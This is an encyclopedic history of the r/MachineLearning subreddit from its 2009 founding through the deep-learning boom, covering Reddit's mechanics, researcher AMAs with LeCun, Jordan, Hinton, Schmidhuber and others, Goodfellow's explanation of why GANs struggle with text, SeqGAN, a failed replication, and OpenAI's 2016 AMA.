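# History of r/MachineLearning from its founding to the deep learning boom

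## How the forum began, 2009 to 2012

r/MachineLearning is a discussion forum on Reddit, a website where people post links and text, vote on one another's posts and comment under them. Its subject is machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples. An archived copy of the forum's front page from February 2021 gives its creation date as 29 July 2009. That is three years before AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and turned much of the field towards deep learning. Well-known researchers later came to the forum to take questions from readers, and people in the field used it to argue about papers, laboratories and conferences.

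### How a subreddit works

Reddit began in 2005 with one page for everything. Over the next two years the company added a few separate sections, on subjects such as programming, science and politics, and in January 2008 it began letting users open their own on a trial basis. These sections are called subreddits, and their names start with r/. The programmer Simon Willison noted the trial on 26 January 2008 in *29 posts tagged “reddit”* and mentioned that he had opened a subreddit for Django, a toolkit for building websites. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) counts about 122,000 accounts that posted or commented between late January and late July 2008, across 1,913 subreddits. By the end of that year, more than two-thirds of Reddit's content was in subreddits on particular subjects, according to Randal Olson's *Retracing the evolution of Reddit through post data*, which uses posts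 from the site's first seven years.

A post is either a link to another page or a text written for the forum. Readers can reply to the post or to each other's comments. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes how Reddit stores each comment with the identifier of the post or comment it answers. Discussions therefore branch like a tree, and two people can pursue a side issue for twenty replies without interrupting everyone else. Each post and comment also has a score, equal to its upvotes minus its downvotes, which Reddit makes slightly inexact to hinder spam bots.

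Reddit users post under account names, which need not resemble their real names. A first-year student can therefore tell a professor that a proof is wrong without risk, but other readers often cannot tell which of the two is the professor. Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules and remove whatever breaks them. They have wide discretion, so two subreddits on similar subjects can have quite different rules.

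Votes decide what people see. Reddit published its code in June 2008, and in that code the default "hot" ranking of a post with a positive score comes from a short formula:

rank = log₁₀(score) + t / 45,000

Here t is the time of submission in seconds, counted from a fixed date. Because of the logarithm, the first ten votes raise a post's score as much as the next ninety. 45,000 seconds is twelve and a half hours, so a post with ten votes ranks level with a post with a hundred submitted twelve and a half hours earlier. Early votes therefore matter a great deal, and the posts that collect them are the ones people can judge at a glance. Olson makes the same point about pictures, which take seconds to enjoy and upvote. The number of images among the top hundred posts on Reddit's front page rose from one on 1 January 2008 to 77 four years later.

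A machine-learning paper may take an afternoon to read, so one would expect the same bias on a research forum, towards striking demonstrations and provocative titles. A thread from late 2021, which survives in a private copy, is a small example. In *ruDALL-E model is open-source*, the user Rybolos announced a Russian image-generating model and attached sample pictures. The top comment, with 15 points, exclaimed over the picture of the Grand Canyon. A comment with further links had one point. The bias probably does little harm on a forum with only a few posts a day, because a regular reader sees everything anyway, but it matters more as the number of posts grows.

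### Neural networks out of fashion

In machine learning, an algorithm works out a rule from examples that people supply, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Given emails marked as spam or not spam, for instance, it finds a rule that fits them and, ideally, new emails too. A neural network, one kind of system that can learn this way, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving each a different weight, and passes the result through a fixed function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors on the examples. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (2023) defines deep learning as the design and use of networks with several hidden layers.

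When the forum opened, many researchers preferred other methods to neural networks, above all the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two classes of examples with the widest possible margin. Functions called kernels let it draw curved boundaries as well as straight ones. It appealed to researchers partly for a theoretical reason, which is that its training problem has a single best solution that standard methods find reliably. Neural network training lacks this guarantee, and its result depends on the starting weights and on many choices the researcher makes by hand. Networks with many layers were also slow and awkward to train with the computers and datasets of the time.

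*The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (2017) gives a rough measure of how the field's preferences changed. It extracted the ten leading topics from about 54,000 abstracts published between 2007 and 2016 and compared them with a list of top algorithms that experts had drawn up in 2007. Only the support vector machine was on both lists, so neural networks, which were on the later one, must have been missing from the first. The comparison is loose, since the experts were choosing algorithms for data mining and the later study counted phrases across the whole field, but it agrees with what people in the field remembered. Late in 2014 Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, wrote in KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* that neural networks had been broadly out of fashion not long before. He quoted the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which they observe that the quest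 for artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds. The analogy suggests that people trying to build intelligence should likewise stop imitating the brain.

Neural network researchers still had a place in machine learning while their approach was out of fashion. Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades, sat on the advisory board of the field's new journal from its launch in 2000.

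### Where researchers talked before

That journal was the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). Until then, the leading journal was *Machine Learning*, published by Kluwer. A year's subscription cost an institution $1,050, authors waited up to a year to see an accepted article in print, and Kluwer did not allow them to post their articles on their personal web pages. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT founded JMLR as a free online alternative that promised reviews within six weeks. In 2001, according to the history on JMLR's website, 39 members of the older journal's board, about two-thirds of the total, resigned to support hers.

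By 2009, papers had become much easier to get. JMLR was free and, from 2007, also hosted workshop and conference proceedings. Some authors also posted preprints (papers made public before peer review), usually on arXiv. Responding to papers was harder. Someone who doubted a result could write to the author, ask a question at a conference, or submit a written reply for peer review. Mailing lists reached many people at once, but much of their traffic was announcements. JMLR used them to announce its launch, and it emailed subscribers about new papers.

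Blogs came closer to conversation. In *Machined Learnings*, a post on his long-running research blog, John Langford (2010) drew attention to a colleague, Paul Mineiro, who was trying to do machine-learning research in public. But a blog's owner picks the subjects, and readers have to know that the blog exists. The comments could be poor too. In May 2008 a blogger recommended a new subreddit named SYSOR, for systems science and operations research, which was full of links on data mining, image recognition and learning theory. That post, *Sub-reddit for Systems Science and OR* (2008), drew four comments. One reader wrote that he had subscribed, two commenters with nearly identical names complained about winter and depression, and a company promoted its search engine. The post is also evidence that people were trading machine-learning links on Reddit more than a year before r/MachineLearning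 existed.

Some researchers felt the field lacked a common place to argue. On 21 July 2009, Cheng Soon Ong (2009) reported in *A Machine Learning Forum* that the researcher Yoav Freund had started a discussion site. Its contributors included several familiar names, but so far it held mostly tutorials and introductory articles. Ong relayed Chris Drummond's remark that the field needed a place for open debate, perhaps a letters section in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In the post, which received no comments, Ong wondered whether Freund's site would be enough or whether published ideas needed some quality control, which would mean more work for reviewers.

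A subreddit with votes is one possible answer to Ong's question. Anyone can raise a subject, criticism stays attached to the work it addresses, and readers do the sorting, so no editor has to find referees. This form of quality control measures what readers like, so a careful objection that few people can follow may earn fewer points than a good joke. The format also did not oblige researchers to reply to criticism of their papers.

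### The founding and the surviving evidence

r/MachineLearning opened eight days after Ong's post. Nothing suggests a connection between the two, and the date may be chance. It was in any case a busy year for new subreddits. r/IAmA, the home of the question-and-answer thread that r/MachineLearning would later take up, had started on 28 May.

It is unclear who created r/MachineLearning, who first moderated it, and what its earliest posts were about. Olson does not include it among the notable subreddits created in 2009, which is unsurprising for a technical forum. Histories of single subreddits are also rare. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* finds only two substantial attempts to divide the history of subreddits into periods and explain it, one of which is Olson's informal study.

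The forum's earliest posts should be identifiable from archived Reddit data. Pushshift, a project that has collected Reddit data since 2015, released every post and comment it could gather from June 2005 to April 2019, about 652 million posts and 5.6 billion comments. The monthly files are also available through Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* used a download from there that runs to December 2009, which covers the forum's first five months. Each record includes the subreddit, the account name, the time and the text, so filtering the files for r/MachineLearning and sorting by date would show the oldest surviving posts. The founder is harder to identify because the records have no field for who created a subreddit. The first account to post may well be the founder's, but that would be a guess.

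Pushshift started about six years after the forum did, so its files may lack posts that authors or moderators had deleted by then, and the scores are those of the day of collection. Researchers still rely on such files. *Exploring usability of Reddit in data science and knowledge processing* (2021) found that over 90 per cent of the papers it reviewed used Pushshift or another ready-made dataset. It suggests that a likely reason is that Reddit's API makes old posts hard to retrieve.

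Saved web pages are needed to see how the forum looked on a given day, including its member count, rules and list of moderators. The main source is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of copies of the web. In August 2025 Reddit decided to block it from most of the site. According to The Verge's report, which Willison excerpted in *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* (2025), the Wayback Machine would be able to copy only Reddit's homepage, and no longer individual threads, comments or user profiles. Reddit said AI companies had been taking its data from the archived copies. Gizmodo's *Reddit Is Blocking the Wayback Machine From Archiving Posts* pointed out that Reddit had earlier promised not to restrict "good faith actors" such as the Internet Archive. The block was still in place in April 2026, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in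 Peril* (2026).

Because the block applies to new copying, a thread from 2010 that the Wayback Machine had not saved by August 2025 is now out of its reach, even if the thread is still on Reddit. Archive Team, a volunteer group that rescues endangered websites, fills only part of the gap. Its status page lists Reddit content from January 2021 to September 2023 as saved and most of the rest as partly saved or not saved at all. Private copies help in places, but they tend to be late. The sidebar in the copy of the 2021 thread, for example, lists the forum's guest sessions only back to February 2014. Access through Reddit itself is also narrowing. In August 2026, Bell (2026) reported in *Old Reddit could be the next casualty of Reddit's war on AI* that the company planned to retire its public API. The bulk files are therefore the best evidence for the forum's first three years, though they record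 what people wrote much better than who was in charge.

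## AlexNet and the question sessions with leading researchers, 2012 to 2015

AlexNet won the 2012 round of a yearly contest in which programs named the main object in a photograph. The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and her students had gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label was not among a program's five guesses. Allowing five guesses makes sense because a photograph often shows several things but has only one official label. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent.

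*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the original paper, describes the network as having 60 million adjustable weights, in five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the whole image, so that a detector for a vertical edge, for example, works wherever the edge is. The idea was decades old. A group at Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had won four image-recognition contests in 2011 with a convolutional network trained on graphics cards, but the datasets were smaller, and most vision researchers kept using their existing methods. The historian Hansen Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards.

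Programmers and students had practical reasons to take an interest. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student, trained AlexNet in his bedroom at his parents' house on a computer with two NVIDIA graphics cards, equipment a keen amateur could afford. Newcomers also needed less specialist knowledge than before, as Andrew Ng and Adam Coates, who led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, explained in a session on r/MachineLearning on 14 April 2015. In excerpts published in Analytics Vidhya's *Key Takeaways from Andrew Ng and Adam Coates AMA on Reddit* (2015), they recall that five years earlier a beginner in computer vision or speech recognition had to learn a great deal about the subject, because people designed by hand the features that programs looked for. By 2015, they said, programs learned most of these features from data, though they admitted that they were probably simplifying a bit.

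### How the sessions worked

Their session was an AMA, short for "Ask Me Anything". The guest opens a thread with a short biography, readers post questions as comments, and the guest answers whichever they like, at any length. Nobody has to approve the questions first, and a question with many votes is hard for the guest to overlook.

### LeCun on kernels and sampling

Yann LeCun took questions on 15 May 2014, three months after the earliest session on the forum's own list. He had recently become director of Facebook's AI research laboratory and was also a professor at New York University. He had worked on convolutional networks since the 1980s, including the years when support vector machines were in favour, and he had firm opinions about the rival method. In the answers collected in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he called kernel methods, the family that includes the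 support vector machine, "glorified template matching". The formula for a trained kernel machine makes the remark easier to follow. Given a new input x, the machine computes

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ) + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, and the kernel K measures how similar the new input is to each of them. Training sets the weights α and the constant b. The machine adds up the weighted similarities, using a kernel that the researcher usually picks in advance. A deep network also learns which features to compare, layer by layer, and LeCun argued that kernel methods could not learn complicated features in the same way. He had worked on the same corridor at Bell Labs as the inventors of the support vector machine, and for a time he was the boss of one of them, Vladimir Vapnik. Results since 2014 on images, speech and text have supported LeCun's view, though kernel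 methods are still useful on small datasets.

He also compared the three groups that had kept neural networks going, in Toronto, Montreal and New York. All three had worked on unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from data without labels, but they went about it differently. In Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov liked Boltzmann machines. A Boltzmann machine assigns an energy E(x) to every possible state x of its units, and gives that state the probability

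P(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−E(x)) over all states. A network of only 100 on-off units has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, far too many to add up one by one. Researchers get round this by drawing random samples from the network during training, which is slow and gives noisy estimates. LeCun thought the idea beautifully simple, but said that it scaled badly and that he "totally" hated sampling. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, which minded sampling less, worked among other things on denoising auto-encoders, networks that learn to restore an input after someone has corrupted it. LeCun's own group in New York preferred sparse auto-encoders, which describe an input with a few active units and rebuild it from them. Their advantage, he said, was that they scaled well.

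He was right about Boltzmann machines, which few people train today. Removing noise proved more fruitful for images, and many current image generators work by doing it repeatedly. In a July 2016 question session on Quora, LeCun instead named adversarial training as the most important recent technique, according to KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* (2016). In adversarial training, one network produces fake examples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. It led image generation for several years before the noise-removing methods overtook it.

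His broader forecast has proved more accurate. He told the forum in 2014 that everyone agreed the future lay in unsupervised learning, although few believed they had a good way to do it. Among the promising areas for newcomers, he listed methods that learn by predicting sequences. Language models now learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text.

Readers also asked LeCun about Numenta and Vicarious, two companies that claimed inspiration from the brain. He thought Vicarious was mostly hype and that Numenta had received more publicity than it deserved. He advised asking anyone who made such claims for their error rate on ImageNet or on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When readers asked Schmidhuber about Numenta's method ten months later, he too saw no evidence that it would lead to more powerful AI.

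Asked about his hopes and fears for AI, LeCun replied that it would arrive gradually and be no more or less disruptive than indoor plumbing, vaccines or the car. In another answer, he said that machines intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence were still very far off, but that people should take the problem very seriously. Within days, a commenter copied both answers to LessWrong, a forum with many readers worried about that threat. In the discussion there, the answers were used to argue that experts mean such different things by "AI risk" that a yes or no from them reveals little.

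### Jordan and Hinton on the brain

Michael I. Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, was the guest in September 2014. He was best known for probabilistic models, and he saw machine learning as statistical inference and decision-making under a newer name. *Michael Jordan 2014 Reddit* (velvel, 2014), a reader's notes in Chinese dated 17 September, quotes his remark that machine-learning researchers in the 1980s and 1990s kept discovering that statisticians had had their ideas first. His examples included decision trees, logistic regression and kernels.

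One reader asked whether models tailored to particular problems would eventually beat the "boringly similar" deep networks. Jordan apologised for not answering directly and instead gave his view of deep learning as a whole. Enginius' *About Deep Learning by Michael Jordan*, on a Korean blog, reproduces the reply at length. Jordan was pleased by the success, especially that of his old friend LeCun, and took "deep" to mean simply that a system had layers, as many engineered systems do. As he understood it, most of the successes came from massive amounts of labelled data and from backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error, layer by layer, to find how to change each weight. Networks trained this way could memorise huge numbers of patterns, interpolate smoothly between them and discard irrelevant detail. Jordan found the mixture appealing but did not think it especially "neural".

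Jordan's view came partly from his time as a doctoral student, when researchers tried to use only learning rules that a brain might plausibly follow, such as strengthening the connection between two units that are active together. Then David Rumelhart began to explore backpropagation, which ignored that restriction, and the networks suddenly became much more powerful. Jordan concluded that engineers should not tie themselves to "cartoon models" of something nobody yet understood.

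He repeated the point in an interview on 3 October with Lee Gomes (2014) for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, titled *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*. He told Gomes it was "patently false" that deep learning took advantage of an understanding of how the brain works. Jordan later publicly objected that the magazine had distorted his views, particularly in its title and introduction.

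In November a reader asked Hinton, who was taking questions on the forum, about Jordan's interview with Gomes. According to KDnuggets, Hinton shared Jordan's feelings about the recent hype but replied that much of the motivation for deep networks had come from looking at the brain. He also saw a small chance that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses backpropagation, whereas Jordan had told Gomes that the brain pretty clearly does not. They disagreed less than it seems, because Hinton was describing where the ideas came from, while Jordan mainly objected to people who treated a resemblance to the brain as evidence that a system worked. How the brain learns is still an open question, but in practice engineers have mostly taken Jordan's side and judge a network by its results.

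Jordan's other judgements have a mixed record. He doubted that a network would develop good internal representations on its own, and preferred to write the desired properties into the training objective. Developers of large language models instead train them to predict text and find abilities that nobody specified. Jordan also predicted to Gomes that funding would dry up after too many broken promises, causing a "big-data winter" within two to five years, which did not happen. But his complaint that much machine-learning research lacked error bars is still fair. Gradient Flow's *Bits from the Data Store*, a newsletter for people who work with data, highlighted the part of his AMA about consulting for companies. He said he rarely used neural networks in that work because clients wanted things like reliable error bars on database queries, answers within a fixed time, or evidence that one variable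 caused another.

### Hinton on pooling and translation

Hinton was just as willing to criticise methods used by his own side, including max-pooling, a step that follows several of AlexNet's convolutional layers. Max-pooling divides a layer's output into small regions and keeps only the largest value from each. If a region holds the values 3, 9, 1 and 4, for example, the next layer receives the 9 but not its position in the region. This saves computation and makes the network less sensitive to small shifts in the picture. Hinton told the forum that pooling was "a big mistake" and that its working so well was a disaster, as KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* reports. A network that discards positions may detect two eyes and a mouth but not whether they are arranged as a face.

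Hinton proposed replacing max-pooling with capsules, small groups of neurons that work as a unit, which he likened to the columns of cells in the cortex. He hoped that capsules would also be harder to fool with the tiny changes to an image that other researchers had recently used to make networks misclassify it. He and two colleagues published a working design in 2017, but capsules did not displace ordinary networks, and researchers soon managed to fool capsules too. Max-pooling still became less important, because later convolutional networks often shrink the image in other ways and many newer vision models cut it into patches at the start.

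On translation his forecast was nearly exact. A reader reminded him that he had recently said computers were a very long way from understanding sentences, and he answered that recurrent networks had since made him more hopeful. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary of what it has read from each step to the next. In the new systems, one such network, the encoder, reads an English sentence, and its final state stands for the "thought" in that sentence. A second network, the decoder, starts from this state and gives a probability for every French word that could come first. The system picks a word and feeds it back in, then gets probabilities for the second word, and continues until it picks a full stop. If the French words are w₁, w₂ and so on, then

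log P(French sentence | English sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …

where every term on the right also depends on the English sentence. Training takes pairs of sentences that people have already translated and uses backpropagation through both networks to make the correct French more probable.

Hinton said that systems of this kind already beat the best earlier ones trained on the same amount of data, and that Google had needed less than one person-year to build its version, not counting its enormous computing infrastructure. He expected them within a few years to replace phrase-based translation, which pieces a sentence together from stored fragments. He also imagined one encoder and one decoder for each language. A Dutch sentence with translations in 25 languages could then train the Dutch encoder through 25 decoders at once.

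Google began moving its public translation service to encoder and decoder networks in late 2016, only two years later. It soon had one model handling many languages, so separate networks for each language proved unnecessary. From 2017 researchers increasingly replaced the recurrent networks with the transformer, which processes all the words of a sentence together. Hinton was too optimistic about video. He said he would be disappointed if, in five years, no system could watch a YouTube clip and tell a story about what happened. By late 2019 programs could caption short clips, but models that could follow a long video and recount it came several years later.

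### Schmidhuber and the missing code

Schmidhuber's session began on 4 March 2015, and he was still answering questions on 6 March and later. In the most popular question, a reader asked why his group did not post the code behind its contest wins, including one for outlining structures in images of brain tissue, and said that impressive results were of little help to other researchers without the code. Papers seldom record every setting that a result depends on, so people trying to reproduce a result from the text alone can lose weeks to a missing detail.

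According to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, Schmidhuber first pointed to what his group had released, including PyBrain, a widely used machine-learning library, and the recurrent-network code of his former student Alex Graves. He said some of the rest was tied up in industrial projects. He then conceded that the group had recently published less than it could have, and promised more, including a successor to PyBrain. The successor, Brainstorm, appeared later that year, but its developers eventually abandoned it as better-supported libraries took over. Two of his students were already working on Brainstorm, so its release can't be credited to the forum. Users did, however, vote an awkward question to the top of the page and get a partial admission in reply.

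Another reader asked why Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were always seen talking to one another, at conferences and on the social network Google+, but never to Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber attributed this partly to distance and separate funding. He said he had also stayed away from NIPS, the field's main conference, in the years when it favoured kernel methods, and that flying across the Atlantic had become a nuisance after September 2001. He then listed his connections to them, including a paper with Bengio in 2001 and former students who had gone on to work with Hinton and LeCun.

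The paper with Bengio concerned vanishing gradients, the problem that had led Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter to develop long short-term memory (LSTM). The translation systems Hinton described used this type of recurrent network. To train a recurrent network, backpropagation sends the error signal back through the sequence one step at a time. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, only about 0.00003 of it remains after 100 steps, and the network can hardly learn from anything early in the sequence. An LSTM has a memory cell that can pass its contents from one step to the next almost unchanged, with gates that control what enters and leaves, so the signal fades much more slowly. A reader asked how they had thought of something so complicated, and Schmidhuber replied that it followed "almost naturally" from Hochreiter's 1991 analysis of the problem.

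He called recurrent networks the ultimate neural networks because they can in principle run any program. The largest at the time had about a billion connections. He expected networks with a trillion soon at the same price, and thought many tasks in language, speech and video might then become trivial. He was right about scale, since models have reached that size and do many of those tasks well, but most of the largest are transformers rather than recurrent networks.

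### Ng and Coates on careers and computing power

Many readers came to the sessions for career advice, and the guests did not always agree. LeCun said plainly that a PhD mattered for joining a good research team in industry, according to the blog post *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun* (2014). Ng and Coates said that Baidu hired for skills, not degrees, and that many top researchers had no doctorate. They recommended online courses, personal projects and contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Both men had some interest in giving this advice, since Baidu was recruiting and Ng had co-founded the course company Coursera, but it was also encouraging for programmers new to the field.

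In another, less encouraging answer, they said that the most advanced deep learning research was moving to supercomputers, and that Ng had found it easier to get the machines and data inside a company. He hoped governments would pay for universities to catch up. Three years after Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on a computer in his bedroom, amateurs could still learn deep learning at home but were less likely to set a record there.

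### What readers made of the sessions

Researchers were not yet sure what to make of the format. The day after LeCun's session, the signal processing blog Nuit Blanche published *Reddit, Meetups* (2014), which discussed the session alongside a plan to broadcast a talk by Ng to four European meetups at once. The post asked whether this was a new way to communicate. One commenter asked how many people were interested in it and why they did not use Google+ instead. By 2016, KDnuggets could explain a Quora session to its readers by comparing it to a Reddit AMA.

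Bloggers also shared the answers outside the forum. The Korean blogger posted Jordan's English text beside a translation that he cheerfully called a mistranslation. xcorr's *be like mike michael jordans reading list* (2015) shared Jordan's list of recommended books, which had circulated online for years and which he extended in his AMA. The list opens with several textbooks on statistics and probability. According to velvel, Jordan expected people to read such books three times, barely understanding them the first time, starting to understand them the second, and finding that it all seems obvious the third.

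The sessions are weak evidence of everyday life on r/MachineLearning. These five took place within eleven months, and most other days had no famous guest. People ask a well-known professor for predictions, career advice and opinions of rivals, and they probably talk differently among themselves. Some may have visited only for the guest. The blogs also selected what their writers found interesting. FastML prints many of LeCun's answers without the questions and leaves out any questions he ignored.

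## Papers, laboratories and conferences as daily subjects, 2015 to 2018

Between the question sessions, much of the talk on r/MachineLearning was about new papers. Someone would post a link to a preprint, tagged [R] for research in the title, and readers would ask roughly what a referee would ask: whether the idea was new, whether the code was available, and whether the authors had compared their method with a strong baseline. A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat, and if it is badly tuned, even a weak new method can look like an improvement. Sometimes an author answered within hours.

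Readers often could not tell how much a pseudonymous critic knew, though some researchers posted under their own names. People outside the forum were more likely to cite these researchers' comments, so the surviving record probably makes the discussions look more expert than they usually were.

### Why GANs struggled with text

In 2016, Ian Goodfellow, who had invented the generative adversarial network (GAN), commented in a thread about using GANs for text. He explained why a method that worked well on pictures was so hard to apply to sentences. GANs were the basis of the adversarial training that LeCun praised on Quora that July.

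The network that makes the fakes, called the generator or G, starts from a list of random numbers z. The one that judges them, the discriminator or D, gives the probability that an example is real. They compete over a single quantity:

V = average of log D(x) over real examples x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over fakes

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to make V larger and the generator's weights to make V smaller. If D gives a fake picture a 10 per cent chance of being real, that picture contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11, to the second average. If the generator improves until D gives its picture a 60 per cent chance, the contribution falls to log 0.4, or about −0.92.

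The generator improves using the gradient, which measures how much the discriminator's output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.500 and the gradient shows that a brighter pixel would look more realistic. Training then uses backpropagation to adjust the generator's weights, and next time the pixel has a brightness of 0.501. Over thousands of these small changes, the generator's output gradually turns from noise into a face.

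Words cannot be adjusted in small steps like this. A text generator assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and then selects one. A tiny change in its weights usually leaves the selected word, and therefore the discriminator's output, unchanged. Occasionally the change results in a different word, and the output jumps. Either way, there is no slope to follow. Goodfellow gave the example of a generator that has produced the word "penguin". It cannot move to "penguin + .001" on the next step, because no such word exists, and has to go all the way to "ostrich".

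Adding 0.001 to the list of numbers a computer uses to store a word would produce a list that matches no word in the vocabulary. Real text contains only real words, so the discriminator could spot the fake from that alone.

The comment is unusually easy to trace because Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) quoted it, with the address of the r/MachineLearning thread, in their slides for a talk on *SeqGAN* at the AAAI conference on 7 February 2017. In the paper of the same name, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) credit the same point to Goodfellow, but their reference list gives only his name, the year, the title "Generative adversarial networks for text" and a shortened link. A reader without the slides could easily take this for an ordinary publication. Other papers may also draw on the forum without naming it, so counting the ones that mention Reddit would probably underestimate its use.

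### How SeqGAN got round the problem

SeqGAN uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The generator's action is to choose the next word, given the words so far. When the sentence is complete, the discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote it, which is used as the reward. This reward is enough to train the generator, without calculating how it would change if a word were slightly different.

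A score for a whole sentence does not show which words deserve the credit. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate the value of each word by finishing the sentence many times. Suppose the generator has written "I caught a" and is considering "penguin" and "cold". It completes the sentence several times from each word, choosing the remaining words at random according to its own probabilities, and the discriminator scores the results. If the sentences with "penguin" average 0.3 and those with "cold" average 0.8, then "cold" was the better choice. The change to the generator's weights is proportional to

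Σ Q(wₜ) × gradient of log G(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the positions in the sentence and Q(wₜ) is the average score that follows the choice of word wₜ. This gradient is available, because although a word cannot change slightly, its probability can. Words that lead to convincing sentences gain more probability than words that do not.

The generator first trains in the ordinary way, called maximum likelihood training, by learning to give high probability to the next word in real text. The discriminator also trains in advance, and then the two take turns. If the generator trains for too long before the discriminator catches up, the scores become misleading.

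To measure success exactly in their main experiment, Yu and colleagues used a recurrent network with random weights as the source of the "true" data. It generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 symbols each, and it could calculate the probability of any sequence that another model wrote. On a score based on these probabilities, where lower is better, SeqGAN got 8.736, against 9.038 for maximum likelihood training alone and 10.310 for random symbols. They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge 60 short poems. The experts took SeqGAN's poems for human work about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for maximum likelihood and 60 per cent for the real poems.

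These are real gains, but there were good reasons to question how they were measured. The first measure favours sequences to which the artificial author assigns high probability, so a generator could score well by repeating a few safe sequences. The experts also doubted four in ten of the genuine poems, which suggests that twenty characters were too few to tell genuine poems from generated ones. Longer text was much less convincing. One sample in the slides, from a model trained on Barack Obama's speeches, begins "i stood here today i have one and most important thing".

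Other researchers tried different ways around the obstacle and had similar difficulty. In *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, Subramanian, Rajeswar and colleagues reported leading results on Chinese poems without reinforcement learning, but admitted that adversarial methods still lagged far behind those based on likelihood. The matter was largely settled by 2022, when Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai observed in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* that the breakthrough in text had come from very large transformers trained by maximum likelihood, such as GPT-3.

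Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also gave a deeper explanation than the penguin example. Suppose a model uses the word "the" too rarely. A discriminator could use this to identify the model's sentences, and the remedy would be to make "the" more probable. But for the simplest kind of language model, maximum likelihood training just counts words in real text, so it gets the frequency of "the" right immediately. They proved that for a broad family of models the two approaches reach the same result, but adversarial training does so less directly. Their argument requires the model to be flexible enough. If a model must treat every age from zero to some maximum as equally common, maximum likelihood sets the maximum at the age of the oldest person alive, 119 in their example. About one in six people the model generates is then older than 100, which any discriminator would detect.

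The likelihood of an image is often hard to compute, and a GAN doesn't need it, but a language model can compute the likelihood of a text by multiplying the probabilities of successive words. So Goodfellow had correctly described an obstacle, but overcoming it turned out to matter less than people expected in 2016. Part of SeqGAN's method did return in a new form. Chatbot developers commonly train a model by maximum likelihood first and then use reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring its finished answers. That second model usually learns which answers people prefer, rather than how to tell generated text from real text.

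### A failed replication

Readers could also test a paper by running its code. In September 2018 one reported on the forum that he could not reproduce the results of a paper from that year's CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The paper proposed replacing convolutional layers with layers that add fixed random noise to their input and learn only how to combine the results. The reader had found a mistake in how the released code calculated accuracy, and his figures were several percentage points lower than the published ones. The paper's first author replied in the thread and promised to rerun the experiments.

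The conference's referees could hardly have caught this, since they seldom have time to retrain a network. The check also depended on the authors' openness, and a group that released nothing would have escaped it. The following year the conference, renamed from NIPS to NeurIPS, introduced a reproducibility checklist and encouraged authors to submit their code. Many researchers had been asking for such changes for years, so one thread deserves little of the credit. The case also does not show how often published results failed, because readers who get the expected number have little reason to start a thread about it.

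### The laboratories take questions

From 2016, the question sessions were often with whole laboratories. OpenAI's research team held one on r/MachineLearning on 9 January 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of OpenAI*. OpenAI had announced itself less than a month earlier as a non-profit laboratory that would work for the benefit of humanity. Seven people answered questions, including Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director and one of the three creators of AlexNet.

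Several readers asked how open OpenAI would really be. In the selection of answers that Futurism published, Sutskever said "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI. For the time being, the team would publish papers and code, but it would think hard about how to share any discovery that made malicious software easy to build. Another reader asked what would happen if openness and safety conflicted. Brockman answered that safety would come first, and that every policy except the basic mission could change. He expected to write proprietary code for companies only in very rare cases.

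The answers probably read differently now than they did then. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and offered its later language models mainly through a paid service, so the exceptions Brockman had called "very rare" became its main business. But within a month of the launch, Sutskever and Brockman had already declined to promise that OpenAI would publish everything, a promise some people now accuse it of abandoning.

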